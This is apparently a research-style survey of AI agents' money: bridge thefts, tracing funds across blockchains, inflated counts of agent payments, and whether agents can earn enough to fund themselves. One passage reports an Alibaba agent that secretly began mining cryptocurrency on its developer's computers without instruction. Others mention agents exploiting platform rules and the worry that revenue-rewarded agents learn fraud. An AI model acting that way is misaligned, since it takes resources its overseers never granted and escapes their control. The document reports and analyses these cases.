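Faulty code caused most of the losses before 2023. Ahmadvand and colleagues attribute 88% of the losses since then to how people set up the bridges: who held the keys, how many signers had to agree, and whom the signers relied on for information. A code audit will not find these weaknesses, but a careful user often can. In 21 of the 29 cases of this kind, the problem was visible in public blockchain data before the attack. The researchers also built an AI-based checker, which matched their hand-written software on 94.6% of the answers that software could decide. A deployer could plausibly have an agent run such a check before using a bridge.

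A withdrawal limit helps even against an unforeseen attack. If a bridge holds *V*, allows an initial withdrawal of *C*, and adds *r* to the allowance each day, a thief who has *t* days before someone stops the bridge can take at most the smaller of *V* and *C* + *rt*. With $1 million available at once, another $1 million a day, and a stop after one hour, the maximum is about $1.04 million. In the researchers' model of past attacks, limits and an emergency stop reduce losses from $3.52 billion to $123 million.

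That estimate depends on quick detection and on the attacker being unable to remove the limit. If the attack went unnoticed for ten days, the same allowance would let the attacker withdraw $11 million. In November 2026, an attacker withdrew $2.2 million from Arcus Perps, a trading service, and according to DefiLlama, the bridge's rate limit blocked another $3 million. Such limits also delay honest users' large transfers. The largest CCTP payment that Bitquery mentions, $10 million, would have taken nine days under the example's allowance.

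### Who paid for the Kelp theft

The $292 million theft happened on 18 April 2026. Kelp issues rsETH, a token that represents ether its customers have deposited to earn a return. Its bridge kept rsETH locked on Ethereum and issued copies on other networks. A false message, which only one verifier had to approve, released 116,500 rsETH, about 18% of the supply.

The attacker deposited 89,567 of the tokens in Aave, a lending service, as collateral to borrow ether worth about $193 million, according to Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026). The borrower would never repay, so the people who had supplied that ether were relying on collateral of doubtful value. Parameter, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that withdrawals from Aave reached nearly $10 billion. The research firm Delphi Digital found that within hours borrowers had taken everything available in Aave's main ether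 and stablecoin markets, so the remaining lenders could not easily withdraw.

Two days after the theft, 40,373 rsETH backed claims to 152,577 rsETH on other networks, covering 26.46% of them. Kelp had not yet announced who would bear the loss, so Aave estimated its own losses under two possible ways of dividing it.

| | All rsETH holders share the loss | Only holders outside Ethereum bear it |
|---|---|---|
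| Fall in value of each affected token | 15.12% | 73.54% |
| Aave's loans left without enough collateral | $123.7 million | $230.1 million |
| Shortfall in the main ether pool on Mantle, a smaller network | 9.54% | 71.45% |

The theft is the same in both columns, but Aave's loss nearly doubles in the second. Each loan had slightly more collateral than debt, and this extra collateral absorbs more of a loss when the loss is spread across many loans, so less of it reaches the lenders. Aave's community treasury had $181 million, enough to cover the smaller loss but not the larger one.

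The argument for making holders outside Ethereum bear the loss was that they had accepted the bridge's risk in return for lower fees. A commenter on Aave's report objected that Kelp and LayerZero, the company behind the bridge software, had both promised all holders equal redemption rights. The amount a wrapped token's holder can claim after a theft may therefore depend on a promise in the issuer's documents, which an agent reading only the ledger would miss.

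Holders of rsETH were eventually spared losses. The Block's *DeFi United unveils plan to restore rsETH* describes how an industry group called DeFi United planned to seize the attacker's collateral, redeem it for ether and fill the gaps in the lending pools. Weeks after the theft, Digital Money Box's *Kelp DAO Restores 116K rsETH as Aave Confirms Full Recovery* (2026) reported that Kelp had put more than 116,000 rsETH back into the bridge and that Aave's markets were working normally.

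The description "full recovery" may be too generous. In *When the Peg Breaks*, Li and Xu (2026) calculate a loss of $195.3 million at September 2026 prices, all of it borne by Aave's ether lenders, who had not supplied any rsETH. They find that the seized tokens restored Kelp's backing but the lending pools still had a deficit. This finding can be consistent with accounts of a full recovery, since a lending pool can process deposits and withdrawals normally while it is short of money.

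### Following money across chains

Anyone can follow a token from address to address on a single public blockchain, but moving to another chain splits the trail between two ledgers. A lock-and-mint bridge leaves a fairly clear link, because its messages pair each deposit with the tokens it issues. If a dealer instead pays from its own stock, those tokens have a separate history, so an investigator has to match the order with the payment using the bridge's records, or the amounts and times. The risk of error grows with each match. If an investigator is 95% sure of each one, and the matches are independent, the chance of getting five in a row right is about 77%.

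A theft from the exchange Binance shows what tracing can currently achieve. On 29 October 2026 an attacker took about $6.36 billion from Binance wallets on ten blockchains, which is more than all the bridge losses on DefiLlama's list combined. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* (2026) reports that about $2.7 billion has been frozen and that the attacker still holds roughly $2.4 billion. EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026) reports that Elliptic, another tracing firm, followed about $175 million into some 2,300 bitcoin, a currency with no issuer who could freeze it.

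The analysts kept track of this money when it changed chains, although the crossing made it harder to recover. But this was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, and a few thousand dollars that a badly behaved agent moves through three networks would presumably get much less attention.

Bridges can also help investigators, because stolen money has to pass through a service that may refuse it. After thieves robbed the lending service Kava Lend in November 2026, the Relay bridge blocked about $612,000 of the proceeds, according to DefiLlama.

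Tracing can show that an agent's wallet on Arbitrum received money that began on Ethereum, but even a perfect trace can't show who controls the agent now. The best clue to a deployer's identity may be the first funding payment, perhaps from an exchange account in the deployer's name. Each transfer between blockchains makes it more work for an investigator to trace a wallet's money back to that payment.

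### Assets that do not travel well

Much of what an agent can accumulate is not on a blockchain at all.

| Asset | What the holder really has | Usual way out | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform credits | A prepaid claim on one company's services | Spend them there | Anything unspent |
| Game items | An entry in the publisher's database | Sell them in the game, if the rules allow | The item's use in the game |
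| Account balances | A debt that the company owes the holder | Withdraw the money | Little, if the company pays |
| Reputation | Other people's records of past conduct | Show the records elsewhere | Most of the trust they earned |

A balance is the easiest of these to move, because money is useful everywhere, but the company can delay or refuse a withdrawal. Credits are more restrictive. An agent with $5,000 of credit at a computing provider can run for a long time, but it cannot use the credit to pay for a weather forecast or return it to its deployer. Credits therefore suit a deployer who wants an agent to have resources but not money it can move elsewhere.

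Putting a game item on a blockchain lets its owner transfer it without the publisher's help, but does not make it usable in other games. A sword is useful only in a game whose publisher recognises it, and other publishers have little reason to honour an item they did not sell.

Reputation is also difficult to move. Anyone can copy an agent's ERC-8004 ratings to another network, but a new platform still has to decide whether to believe them.

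### What portability changes

If an agent can take its money elsewhere, platforms have to compete to keep it. Suppose an agent trades $5,000 a month on a platform that charges 1% more than a rival on another network, so moving would save it $50 a month. If the transfer costs $2 and carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $5,000, an expected loss of $5, the move pays for itself in the first month. An agent can repeat this calculation every day. If the agent instead held $5,000 in non-refundable credits, it would have to spend or abandon them before leaving.

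Being able to withdraw assets also protects customers from bad treatment. A platform has less to gain from changing its terms after customers have deposited if it expects them to leave. This protection lasts only while withdrawals are possible, and in the Kelp case lenders who waited a few hours found little left to take out.

The connections that move assets also spread failures. Aave listed rsETH in 11 of its 23 markets, so one badly configured bridge route affected lenders on several networks. Ahmadvand and colleagues point out that a token's weakest part can be on a chain its holder never uses. They therefore score a token by its weakest connection, which is sensible when every copy of the token depends on the same vault.

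Portability also makes assets harder to control from any one place. In November 2026 an attacker used stolen keys to withdraw money from Initia, a blockchain network. Its operators stopped the entire network, which kept some of the money in place but could not recover the about $615,000 that, according to DefiLlama, had already left through another chain. A court order or a platform's rule is similarly limited if the people who must obey it control only one of the places where the money could be.

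Deployers face a smaller version of this problem. An agent that works on five networks normally needs five smart accounts. If each has a $100 daily limit that counts only its own payments, the agent can spend $500 a day. Revoking the agent's key on Base leaves its keys on the other four networks working unless the deployer has linked them. To stop the agent completely, the deployer has to know every network it has reached, including any the agent reached by itself.

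## How much money agents actually move

Estimates of what AI agents spend can differ fifteenfold for the same month. Bloomberg reported that agents had made $24 million of payments over 30 days, citing x402's own website. ForkLog's *Bloomberg's AI Agent Transaction Volumes Overestimated by Fifteenfold* gives the period as 5 February to 7 March 2026. Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* puts the total on the blockchain at about $3 million, and at $1.6 million after an analyst removed wallets that paid themselves or passed money in circles. Levine is a partner at a crypto investment firm and has little reason to understate the figure. The $1.6 million is still an estimate of payments that don't look circular, and some of the payers may not be AI agents.

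### What the ledger leaves out

When someone makes an x402 payment on Base, the USDC contract records the use of a signed authorisation, but the blockchain does not record the web request that made the transfer an x402 purchase. Shops, trading venues and bridges use the same kind of authorisation, so researchers usually identify x402 payments by looking for known facilitators.

It is even harder to tell what kind of payer signed the transaction. If an AI agent planning a delivery route, an hourly script, and a person clicking a button each buy the same two-cent weather forecast, the three ledger entries differ only in their addresses and times.

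The usual methods for catching fake activity don't help much with agents. Investigators of crypto exchanges look for accounts that trade around the clock, in identical amounts, using money from a single source. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* points out that legitimate agents do all of this too. Software runs at night, a fixed-price service charges the same amount each time, and a company with 500 agents may well fund them all from one treasury.

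### Why payment counts are cheap to inflate

An operator can make a service look busy by having wallets it controls pay each other. The operator keeps the money, and the facilitator pays the network fees. Operators have an incentive to do this because public websites rank x402 services by number of completed payments, and promoters of some tokens cite the same counts.

*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* estimates that anyone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments in its data for about $355,583 in network fees, or a quarter of a cent each. A second estimate, from a larger sample of receipts, is $142,996, or about a tenth of a cent each. In one group of wallets, called lnpay, 337 payers sent 31.6 million payments to a single address. That address received $415,765 and sent $408,848 back to the wallet that had funded the payers, leaving $6,917, or about one dollar for every 4,500 payments.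 The paper makes no claim about the operator's intent, and some of these transfers may reflect real customers' use, since lnpay advertises a payment gateway.

On 1 January 2026, Coinbase's facilitator, which handled 64% of the payments in the study, began charging a fee for each one. The daily number of payments fell by about 684,000, the largest lasting drop in the data. Several large operators were also winding down in the same weeks, so the fee may not explain the whole drop.

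### Where the money on Base ended up

The study covers 280 days on Base, from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. The researchers selected transfers that used a signed USDC authorisation and went through one of 30 known facilitators. They found 136,708,672 payments worth $44.1 million.

They then checked whether each payment reached anyone outside the payer's own group of wallets. To find these groups, they traced who had first funded each payer and where the recipients sent their money. They grouped wallets that had the same specialised funder or an improbable pattern in their addresses. The researchers did not count exchanges and other widely used services as specialised funders, because strangers can withdraw from the same exchange.

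| Type of payment | What the records show | Share of payments | Share of value | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet paid itself, or the money never left a closed group | 21.20% | 54.08% | $23.9 million |
| Internal | Payer and recipient are in the same group, but some money leaves the group | 63.78% | 16.82% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed | The recipient is outside the payer's group, or the payer is in no known group | 15.02% | 29.09% | $12.8 million |

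Three wallets made most of the fictitious payments. Over about two weeks in November 2025, they paid themselves 27.1 million times, and then all three stopped within two seconds of each other.

Excluding the fictitious payments leaves $20.3 million that could be genuine commerce. Excluding the internal payments as well leaves $12.8 million, of which only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service listed in Coinbase's public catalogue. The researchers therefore place the independent economy between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The upper figure is firmer. The lower one could be too high, because some buyers from listed services may have hidden links to the seller, or far too low, because it leaves out payments to unlisted private services.

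The internal payments are the hardest to interpret. A company that manages wallets for its customers' agents might fund them from one treasury and record real purchases as transfers between its own addresses. The researchers compare such transfers to entries in a payment processor's own books, which nobody counts as sales by independent merchants. This is a good reason to leave them out of a count of independent purchases, but it also means the 63.8% does not measure fraud. If the researchers give the benefit of the doubt to every group with only one kind of evidence against it, the combined share of fictitious and internal payments falls from 85.0% to 72.4%.

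Other patterns in the data suggest a narrow base of users. Active payers fell from 175,234 in October 2025 to 14,581 in January 2026, while the average number of payments per payer rose from 23 to 832. Wallets in the operators' groups paid at a nearly constant rate day and night. Customers of advertised services bought mostly at particular hours, which suggests that people started many of those purchases, perhaps by giving an agent a task.

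The researchers also had seven people label a sample of 500 payers, and trained statistical models on the labels. The models flagged 87.8% of unattributed payers as behaving like manufactured traffic. The researchers treat this as a rough estimate, because the labellers and the models could mistake an agent's normal, regular behaviour for manufactured traffic.

None of these methods shows whether a payment involves AI. If an independent customer's hourly script buys a forecast, the payment counts towards the genuine economy, even if the script uses no AI. A payment between two AI agents that belong to the same company counts as internal.

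### How much of it comes from AI agents

TRM Labs tried to estimate the agents' share directly. Hodge started with $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments through known facilitators on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025. The first screens removed addresses paying themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten different buyers. That left $25.6 million, although the screens may also have removed some legitimate payments, such as those to a new seller with four customers.

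Hodge then applied two tests for agents. Payers passed the permissive test if their payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. To pass the strict test, they also had to keep up this pattern for months, and either appear in the ERC-8004 registry or pay more than one seller. Payers who passed the strict test accounted for about $154,000 (0.6%) of the $25.6 million, and those who passed the permissive test accounted for about $1.9 million (7.5%). Over 16 months, that averages roughly $10,000 a month under the strict test and $120,000 under the permissive one. Hodge separately reports that agents moved $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026, which is consistent with the strict test.

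The results depend heavily on price variation. Hodge assumes that an agent explores different services while a script repeats one purchase, and warns that this assumption may miss single-purpose agents. An agent that buys the same two-cent forecast every morning would fail both tests. One that books $200 hotel rooms would fail because its average payment is too large.

The tests can also misclassify scripts as agents. Many services charge by use, so even a simple script may pay a different amount each time. Bitquery found a wallet on Base that had paid one address 13.2 million times in 52 days, in 183,820 different amounts. TRM's earlier screens might remove that wallet, but the variation in its payments is weak evidence that an AI chose the purchases. The ERC-8004 condition does not solve this, since anyone can register a script as an agent. The true share could therefore be outside TRM's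 range.

### Why the published totals differ

Some published totals are much larger than TRM's estimate for agents, mainly because they count different things. Visa, working with the data firm Artemis, published a total that excludes payments identified as fake or as tests. Bitquery counted every payment that used the same kind of signature as x402.

| Source | What the figure covers | Period | Value |
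|---|---|---|---|
| Bitquery | All signed USDC authorisations on five networks | August 2026 | $2.59 billion |
| Bitquery | The same, without one bridge contract | August 2026 | $317 million |
| Hodge | Payments through known facilitators on three networks | May 2025 to September 2026 | $52.7 million |
| *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* | Payments through known facilitators on Base | September 2025 to June 2026 | $44.1 million |
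| Visa | x402 payments, without identified fakes and tests | May 2025 to April 2026 | $15.0 million |
| Hodge | Payers that pass a test for agents | May 2025 to September 2026 | $0.15 million to $1.9 million |

The bridge contract in Bitquery's data belongs to Circle's CCTP. The remaining $317 million still includes deposits at a trading venue and purchases from ordinary online shops.

Bitquery identifies agents mainly by how small their payments are, and two repeating loops account for 83% of the payments it attributes to agents. One is the wallet with 13.2 million payments on Base of about 0.7 cents each, totaling about $92,000 over 52 days. The other is on Polygon, where a few hundred addresses made 5.7 million one-cent payments to a few dozen others in August, totaling $57,115. Bitquery's summary gives about $57,000 as the agents' total for both networks, but its detailed figures assign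 that amount to the Polygon loop alone. Without the two loops, about 2.2 million payments a month remain.

Visa's total is smaller than TRM's partly because it stops in April 2026 and excludes identified fakes. It still includes 109.6 million payments, while *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* found only 20.5 million payments on Base to recipients outside the payer's group, over a period that ended two months later. Visa also counts payments on Solana and Polygon, but its filter probably misses many transfers between linked wallets. Visa describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but its totals imply a mean of about 14 cents, so a fraction of a cent can only describe a typical payment. Visa reports about $25,000 in payments over the newer protocol MPP in its first few weeks.

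The most optimistic figure is Chainalysis's cumulative count of x402 payments on Base, which rose from roughly 1,500 in the middle of 2025 to more than 138 million by the third quarter of 2026, as reported in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026). However, a cumulative count can't fall even if payments slow, and more than four-fifths of the payments in the data of *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* came before 2026.

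Chainalysis also found that the median time from a wallet's first deposit to its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes, and that about 90% of qualifying active wallets receive another deposit within 30 days. Grigera Naón takes the repeat deposits as a sign that developers are funding ongoing work. That may be right, but an operator who funds many wallets and keeps cycling the same money through them would also produce both the faster spending and the repeat deposits.

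Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone* describes an earlier Chainalysis analysis, in which payments of at least a dollar rose from 49% of the value on Base in early 2025 to 95%. The 49% must be a share of very little money, because Base had seen so few payments by then. The 95% is compatible with Chainalysis's finding that more than 87% of payments are below ten cents, since a few large payments can be worth more than millions of tiny ones.

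Chainalysis's head of research expects exponential growth. But *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), the law firm Clifford Chance's record of a July discussion, describes a marked fall in x402 volumes and raises the possibility that incentives had produced the early demand. Monthly data in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* also show a fall, with payments on Base peaking at 64.3 million in November 2025 and averaging about 4.4 million a month in the first half of 2026.

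Accounts of how concentrated payments are on Solana also conflict. Bitquery counted more than 800,000 sponsored payments of a cent or less on Solana in one day. No seller received more than 5.4% of them, and Bitquery considers Solana the most market-like of the networks. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* found that one recipient received 64.5% of x402 payments on Solana. Bitquery's count includes spam and isn't limited to known x402 facilitators, so the variety of sellers it found may have little to do with x402.

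TRM's figures for agents also leave out card payments. Visa notes that card networks can handle the payments when agents book flights or manage subscriptions for people, and these never appear on a blockchain. The figures leave out token trading too, and one agent trading with $10,000 could turn over more in an afternoon than the agents TRM counts spend in a month.

### What agents hold

Agents' payments are a poor measure of how much they have. The same money can be counted many times as it circulates. In the lnpay group, for example, a funder put in 10,000 USDC and the main address later received $415,765. Payments also miss money that agents keep, since an agent that receives a million dollars and holds it makes no payments. In October 2024, Truth Terminal's wallet, which a person controlled, held about $1.35 million of one memecoin on paper, nearly nine times the total that passed TRM's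 strict test for all agents over 16 months.

No published figure is a credible estimate of what AI agents hold. The closest comes from ASPERN, a website that tracks vaults, which are smart contracts that pool depositors' money for a manager to invest. In late October 2026, ASPERN's *The autonomous share of capital* listed $4.65 billion in 339 vaults with signs of automated execution, out of $12.23 billion in all the vaults it tracked. Another 2,257 vaults held only $1.01 million in total, or about $450 each. Their operators had declared them software-run or placed them on a venue built for such software.

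ASPERN cautions that an automated manager is not necessarily an AI system. A simple script that moves deposits to whichever lender pays the most interest could also show automated execution. The depositors are normally the ones who gain or lose, so the $4.65 billion is money that software manages for other people. ASPERN's *Where the money moves* acknowledges that the tracker cannot measure balances on centralised exchanges, so the figure is incomplete even as a measure of managed money.

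ASPERN's counts of payers are also unstable. In mid-October, its *Where the agent-managed capital sits* identified an agent behind 1,080 of the 572,437 addresses that had ever paid. By the end of the month, it listed 575 of 37,530. The number of addresses that have ever paid cannot fall, so ASPERN must have changed what it counts.

Wallets using x402 on Base hold 26 different tokens on average, compared with 4 for the broader population, according to Chainalysis figures reported by Crowdfund Insider. These counts don't measure the tokens' value. They may also include tokens the owners didn't choose to hold, since anyone can send tokens to an address, and Bitquery found scammers sending counterfeit stablecoins this way.

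For agents that only buy services, spending gives a rough idea of how much they hold. If the agents in TRM's monthly figure kept three months of spending in reserve, they would hold between $15,000 and $33,000 in total. This method doesn't work for agents that trade or invest, which are the most likely to build up large balances.

Companies that provide wallets could supply much of the missing data. They know their customers' balances, and could find out which wallets an AI model controls and whether a person can override it. They could publish totals for a single day without naming anyone. Because a few wallets may hold most of the money, any sample would need to include all the largest ones and a random selection of the rest. Sellers' records of what they delivered would help separate real purchases from circular transfers.

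Agents that keep their own keys would still be missing. Public registries could cover them if deployers declared which addresses belong to which agents, but Hodge reports that most deployers don't.

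## How an agent earns, and when it covers its own costs

Most agents with wallets depend on a person or company to fund them, and they stop running when the funding stops. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ask what it would take for an agent to earn enough to fund itself. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that acquires and spends the resources it needs to keep running, and acts through digital interfaces without ongoing human involvement. No such agent exists yet, but they consider it a near-term possibility.

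### The break-even condition

By their test, an agent funds itself when its expected revenue over some period, such as a week, at least covers its costs over the same period:

E[*R*] ≥ *C*(inference) + *C*(tools) + *C*(hosting) + *C*(fees) + *C*(retries)

Inference is the cost of running the AI model, tools are outside services such as paid data, and hosting covers the server and storage. Fees are what blockchains charge for transfers, and retries are the cost of failed attempts. E[*R*] is average revenue, with good and bad weeks weighted by how likely they are.

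Costs vary widely. Some agent software uses its model so heavily that it is expensive to run, but Qu and colleagues also cite a figure of about one dollar an hour from MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, for its M2.5 model. If that were the whole bill, an agent running around the clock would cost $24 a day. A reserve of $1,000 would last about 42 days without income. To live on a 5% annual yield without touching its savings, the agent would need about $175,000:

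(24 × 365) / 0.05 = 175,200

Few deployers will give an agent that much, so an agent without a sponsor normally has to earn. Selling services to other agents would not support many agents at present, since the roughly $10,000 a month that TRM attributes to agents under its strict test would pay the running costs of about 14.

### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index, a test by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, consists of 240 projects that freelancers completed for pay, such as animations, floor plans and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept an agent's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. In 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rate of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, the highest published by July 2026.

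Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports a median fee of $200 and a mean fee of $632.60 for the original work. Multiplying either fee by the pass rate gives a rough average revenue per attempt.

| Agent | Pass rate | Revenue per attempt at the median fee | Revenue per attempt at the mean fee | Most it could spend per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (2025) | 2.5% | $5 | $16 | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | $13 | $40 | $50 |
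| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | $17 | $53 | $50 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $32 | $100 | $150 |

The mean is the better guide if agents succeed at expensive projects as often as at cheap ones. This is plausible because the Center found that pass rates did not fall as projects took humans longer. On that assumption, Fable 5 covers its costs if it spends less than $100 per attempt. The Center chose spending caps that most projects would not reach, so Fable 5 may already have been profitable on these projects.

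Failed attempts account for most of an agent's costs. At a pass rate of 15.8%, an agent makes about 6.3 attempts for each one a client accepts. If an attempt costs $30, each accepted project costs about $190, of which about $160 is spent on rejected attempts.

An agent could succeed more often by taking only jobs it does well. In 2025, the successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. But AI models are poor at evaluating finished work. An automated judge that the Center built from a leading model approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human judges did. An agent that relied on a similar check before delivering would send its clients nearly two bad projects for every good one, and would soon have trouble finding more clients.

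The test also leaves out much of a freelancer's job, since it excludes work that requires talking to clients and gives the agent a complete brief. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) cautions that because such tasks are well defined and self-contained, even high scores would not mean that AI could do a whole profession. An agent working for itself would also have to find customers, agree on a price and handle complaints, all of which cost money.

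Prices may fall as agents improve. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, reports that Upwork, a large freelance marketplace, acknowledged that AI was reducing demand for contracts of $500 or less. Clients can now do many of these small jobs themselves with a chatbot. In early 2026 Upwork had 90% more contracts for generative AI and creative production than a year before, but average revenue per contract was 13% lower. Total revenue from these contracts therefore rose by about 65%. The market is growing, but an agent has little to sell if its customers can rent the same model.

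An agent that publishes its writing doesn't need clients. Qu and colleagues cite a developer who reported that an agent had written more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about ten cents a post, or $29 a day, slightly more than our example agent costs. But the figure covers only one week, and the platform paying for the posts could change its rules at any time.

### Running a business

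In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked the model into selling tungsten cubes well below cost.

According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), loss-making weeks largely disappeared in a second phase, after the company switched to newer models, gave the agent better tools and made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The shop expanded to New York and London. A second agent, acting as chief executive, was less useful. It cut discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds, and it approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused.

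These results fall well short of self-funding. People still stocked the shelves, approved purchases and helped the agents out of awkward deals. A shop that had to pay for that help might well have lost money. Anthropic also doesn't say whether its profit figures account for the cost of running the models.

Andon Labs also tests models in a simulated vending business. The research organisation Epoch AI explains that the second version, Vending-Bench 2, simulates a year of business with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands, and scores a model by its average final balance over five runs. In a related contest where models competed for the same customers, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Even if all of that were profit, it would be about $31 a day.

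Andon Labs' real businesses have done worse. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported in April 2026 that an agent called Luna had received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders considered unlikely. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a reporter's account that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, so they do not depend on the shop's takings.

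Andon Labs' café in Stockholm is the clearest case of an agent that doesn't cover its own costs. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, the bill for the AI model matches or exceeds the café's revenue, even before counting coffee, rent or wages. A better model might order stock more sensibly, but the café would struggle under any manager with so few sales.

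### Issuing tokens

An agent can also create a cryptocurrency token and sell it to people who like the agent or expect the price to rise. The income can be large, as Truth Terminal's memecoin holdings showed, and the agent doesn't need to finish any job to get it. Luna, a virtual singer unrelated to the shop manager, has a token, more than a million TikTok followers and a wallet used to pay the winners of a mural contest. Many tokens offer holders only the chance to resell them, but holders of AIXBT, another agent's token, also get access to a market analysis tool, which gives them some reason to keep the token.

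Spore.fun, launched in 2024, uses tokens to fund families of agents. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes agents that run in sealed hardware with their own wallets and social media accounts, issue tokens to pay their costs, and create successors. Some lines survived market pressure and others died out, and some agents exploited quirks in the platform's rules. These agents come closer to funding themselves than any of the shops do, but Qu and colleagues point out that most such agents depend on a single source of income, usually memecoins, so one change in a platform's policy could cut off that income.

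An agent's own tokens are also worth less than their market price suggests. Such tokens often trade through a pool, a smart contract that holds both the token and dollars and sets the price so that the product of the two amounts stays constant. Suppose a pool has 1 million tokens and $10,000, so the price is one cent. If the agent holds 4 million tokens, they are worth $40,000 on paper. But selling them all would leave the pool with 5 million tokens and $2,000, so the agent would receive only $8,000. At $24 a day, that pays for 333 days, while $40,000 would pay for 1,667.

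### Income at someone else's expense

Some ways of making money cost an agent little because someone else pays. Marino and Juels describe how researchers at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, discovered that an agent they were developing had secretly begun mining cryptocurrency without being told to. Mining uses computing power to earn newly issued coins, and Alibaba was paying for the computers.

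This shows that an agent can start seeking money when its task doesn't call for it, though not that the agent wanted to fund itself or would have known what to do with the coins. Marino and Juels expect cryptocurrency to be a common target of such behaviour, because money helps with almost any goal. Qu and colleagues worry about a slower process, in which an agent rewarded for revenue learns that spam or fraud pays better than honest work. They expect training in legal and ethical limits to make this less likely, but not to rule it out.

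Agents can also take money from smart contracts with flaws in their code. In December 2025, researchers working with Anthropic published tests on simulated copies of blockchains, where nobody could lose real money. Two models searched 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws and found two flaws that would have allowed the theft of $3,694. Running one of the models, GPT-5, cost $3,476, leaving a theoretical profit of $218.

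That margin was thin, but it was calculated after subtracting the cost of searching the contracts that yielded nothing. Models have improved since then, so a search today could well be more profitable. But a thief can usually empty a contract only once, and its developers can run the same search first.

### Trading

An agent can trade at any hour and without customers, but it needs capital. An agent that costs $24 a day to run and trades with $10,000 has to make almost 88% a year to cover its costs. With $1 million, it would need less than 1%.

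The best-known contest with real money is Alpha Arena, which the AI company Nof1 ran in October and November 2025. Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for about two and a half weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max finished about 22% up and a DeepSeek model about 5% up. The other four lost between roughly 31% and 63%, and the six accounts together lost more than a quarter of their money. An experimental version of xAI's Grok won a later round in which the models traded US shares.

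The winner's 22% is weak evidence of skill. Suppose six traders have no skill, and luck gives their returns a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. On average, the best of the six would finish about 25% up. The models could also use derivatives to trade with borrowed money, which makes lucky and unlucky results more extreme.

Longer contests would help, but perhaps not by much. If a trader's true average return is *m* a year and its annual returns have a standard deviation of *s*, it takes about (2*s*/*m*)² years to distinguish that average clearly from luck. A trader that averages 20% a year with a standard deviation of 60% would need 36 years. Few models remain in use for more than a year or two, so an agent could rarely build a long enough record to show skill before its deployer replaced the model.

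### Why a profitable agent can still go broke

An agent that meets the break-even condition on average can still run out of money, because it has to pay its bills every day and its income may be irregular. Suppose our agent, which costs $24 a day to run, has a 5% chance each day of completing a job that pays $600. It earns an average of $30 a day, for an average profit of $6 a day. If it starts with $1,000, it still has about a 44% chance of eventually running out of money.

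To see why, let *q* be the chance that the agent's balance ever falls $24 below its present level. On 95% of days there is no job, and this happens at once. On the other 5%, the balance rises by $576, or 24 steps of $24, and then has to fall 25 steps:

*q* = 0.95 + 0.05*q*²⁵

The solution below 1 is about 0.9808. The agent goes broke if it falls 42 steps below its starting point, and 0.9808⁴² is about 0.44.

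With a larger reserve of about $3,700, or five months of costs, the risk falls to 5%. Steadier work also reduces the risk. If the agent instead has a 25% chance each day of earning $120, its average income is the same, but with $1,000 in reserve its risk of going broke is less than 1%. An agent with little money may therefore be right to prefer small, regular jobs even when large ones pay better on average.

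Running out of money may also be temporary. Hu and Fangting note that an agent on a blockchain can freeze when its wallet is empty and start again when anyone adds funds, even decades later. This assumes that its program and memory still exist. An agent on a rented server may lose both when it misses a payment.

### How much to bet

Agents that trade or gamble can also go broke by staking too much on each opportunity. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out the share of a balance to stake each time to maximise its long-run growth. If a bet wins with probability *p* and pays *b* dollars of profit for each dollar staked, the share is:

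*f* = *p* − (1 − *p*)/*b*

For a bet that wins 55% of the time and pays one dollar of profit for each dollar staked, this is 0.55 − 0.45, or 10%. The table shows what happens to $1,000 over 100 such bets. The typical result is for 55 wins and 45 losses.

| Share of balance staked each time | Typical result | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,455 | $1,647 |
| 10% (the Kelly share) | $1,650 | $2,705 |
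| 20% | $986 | $7,245 |
| 50% | $0.14 | $131,501 |

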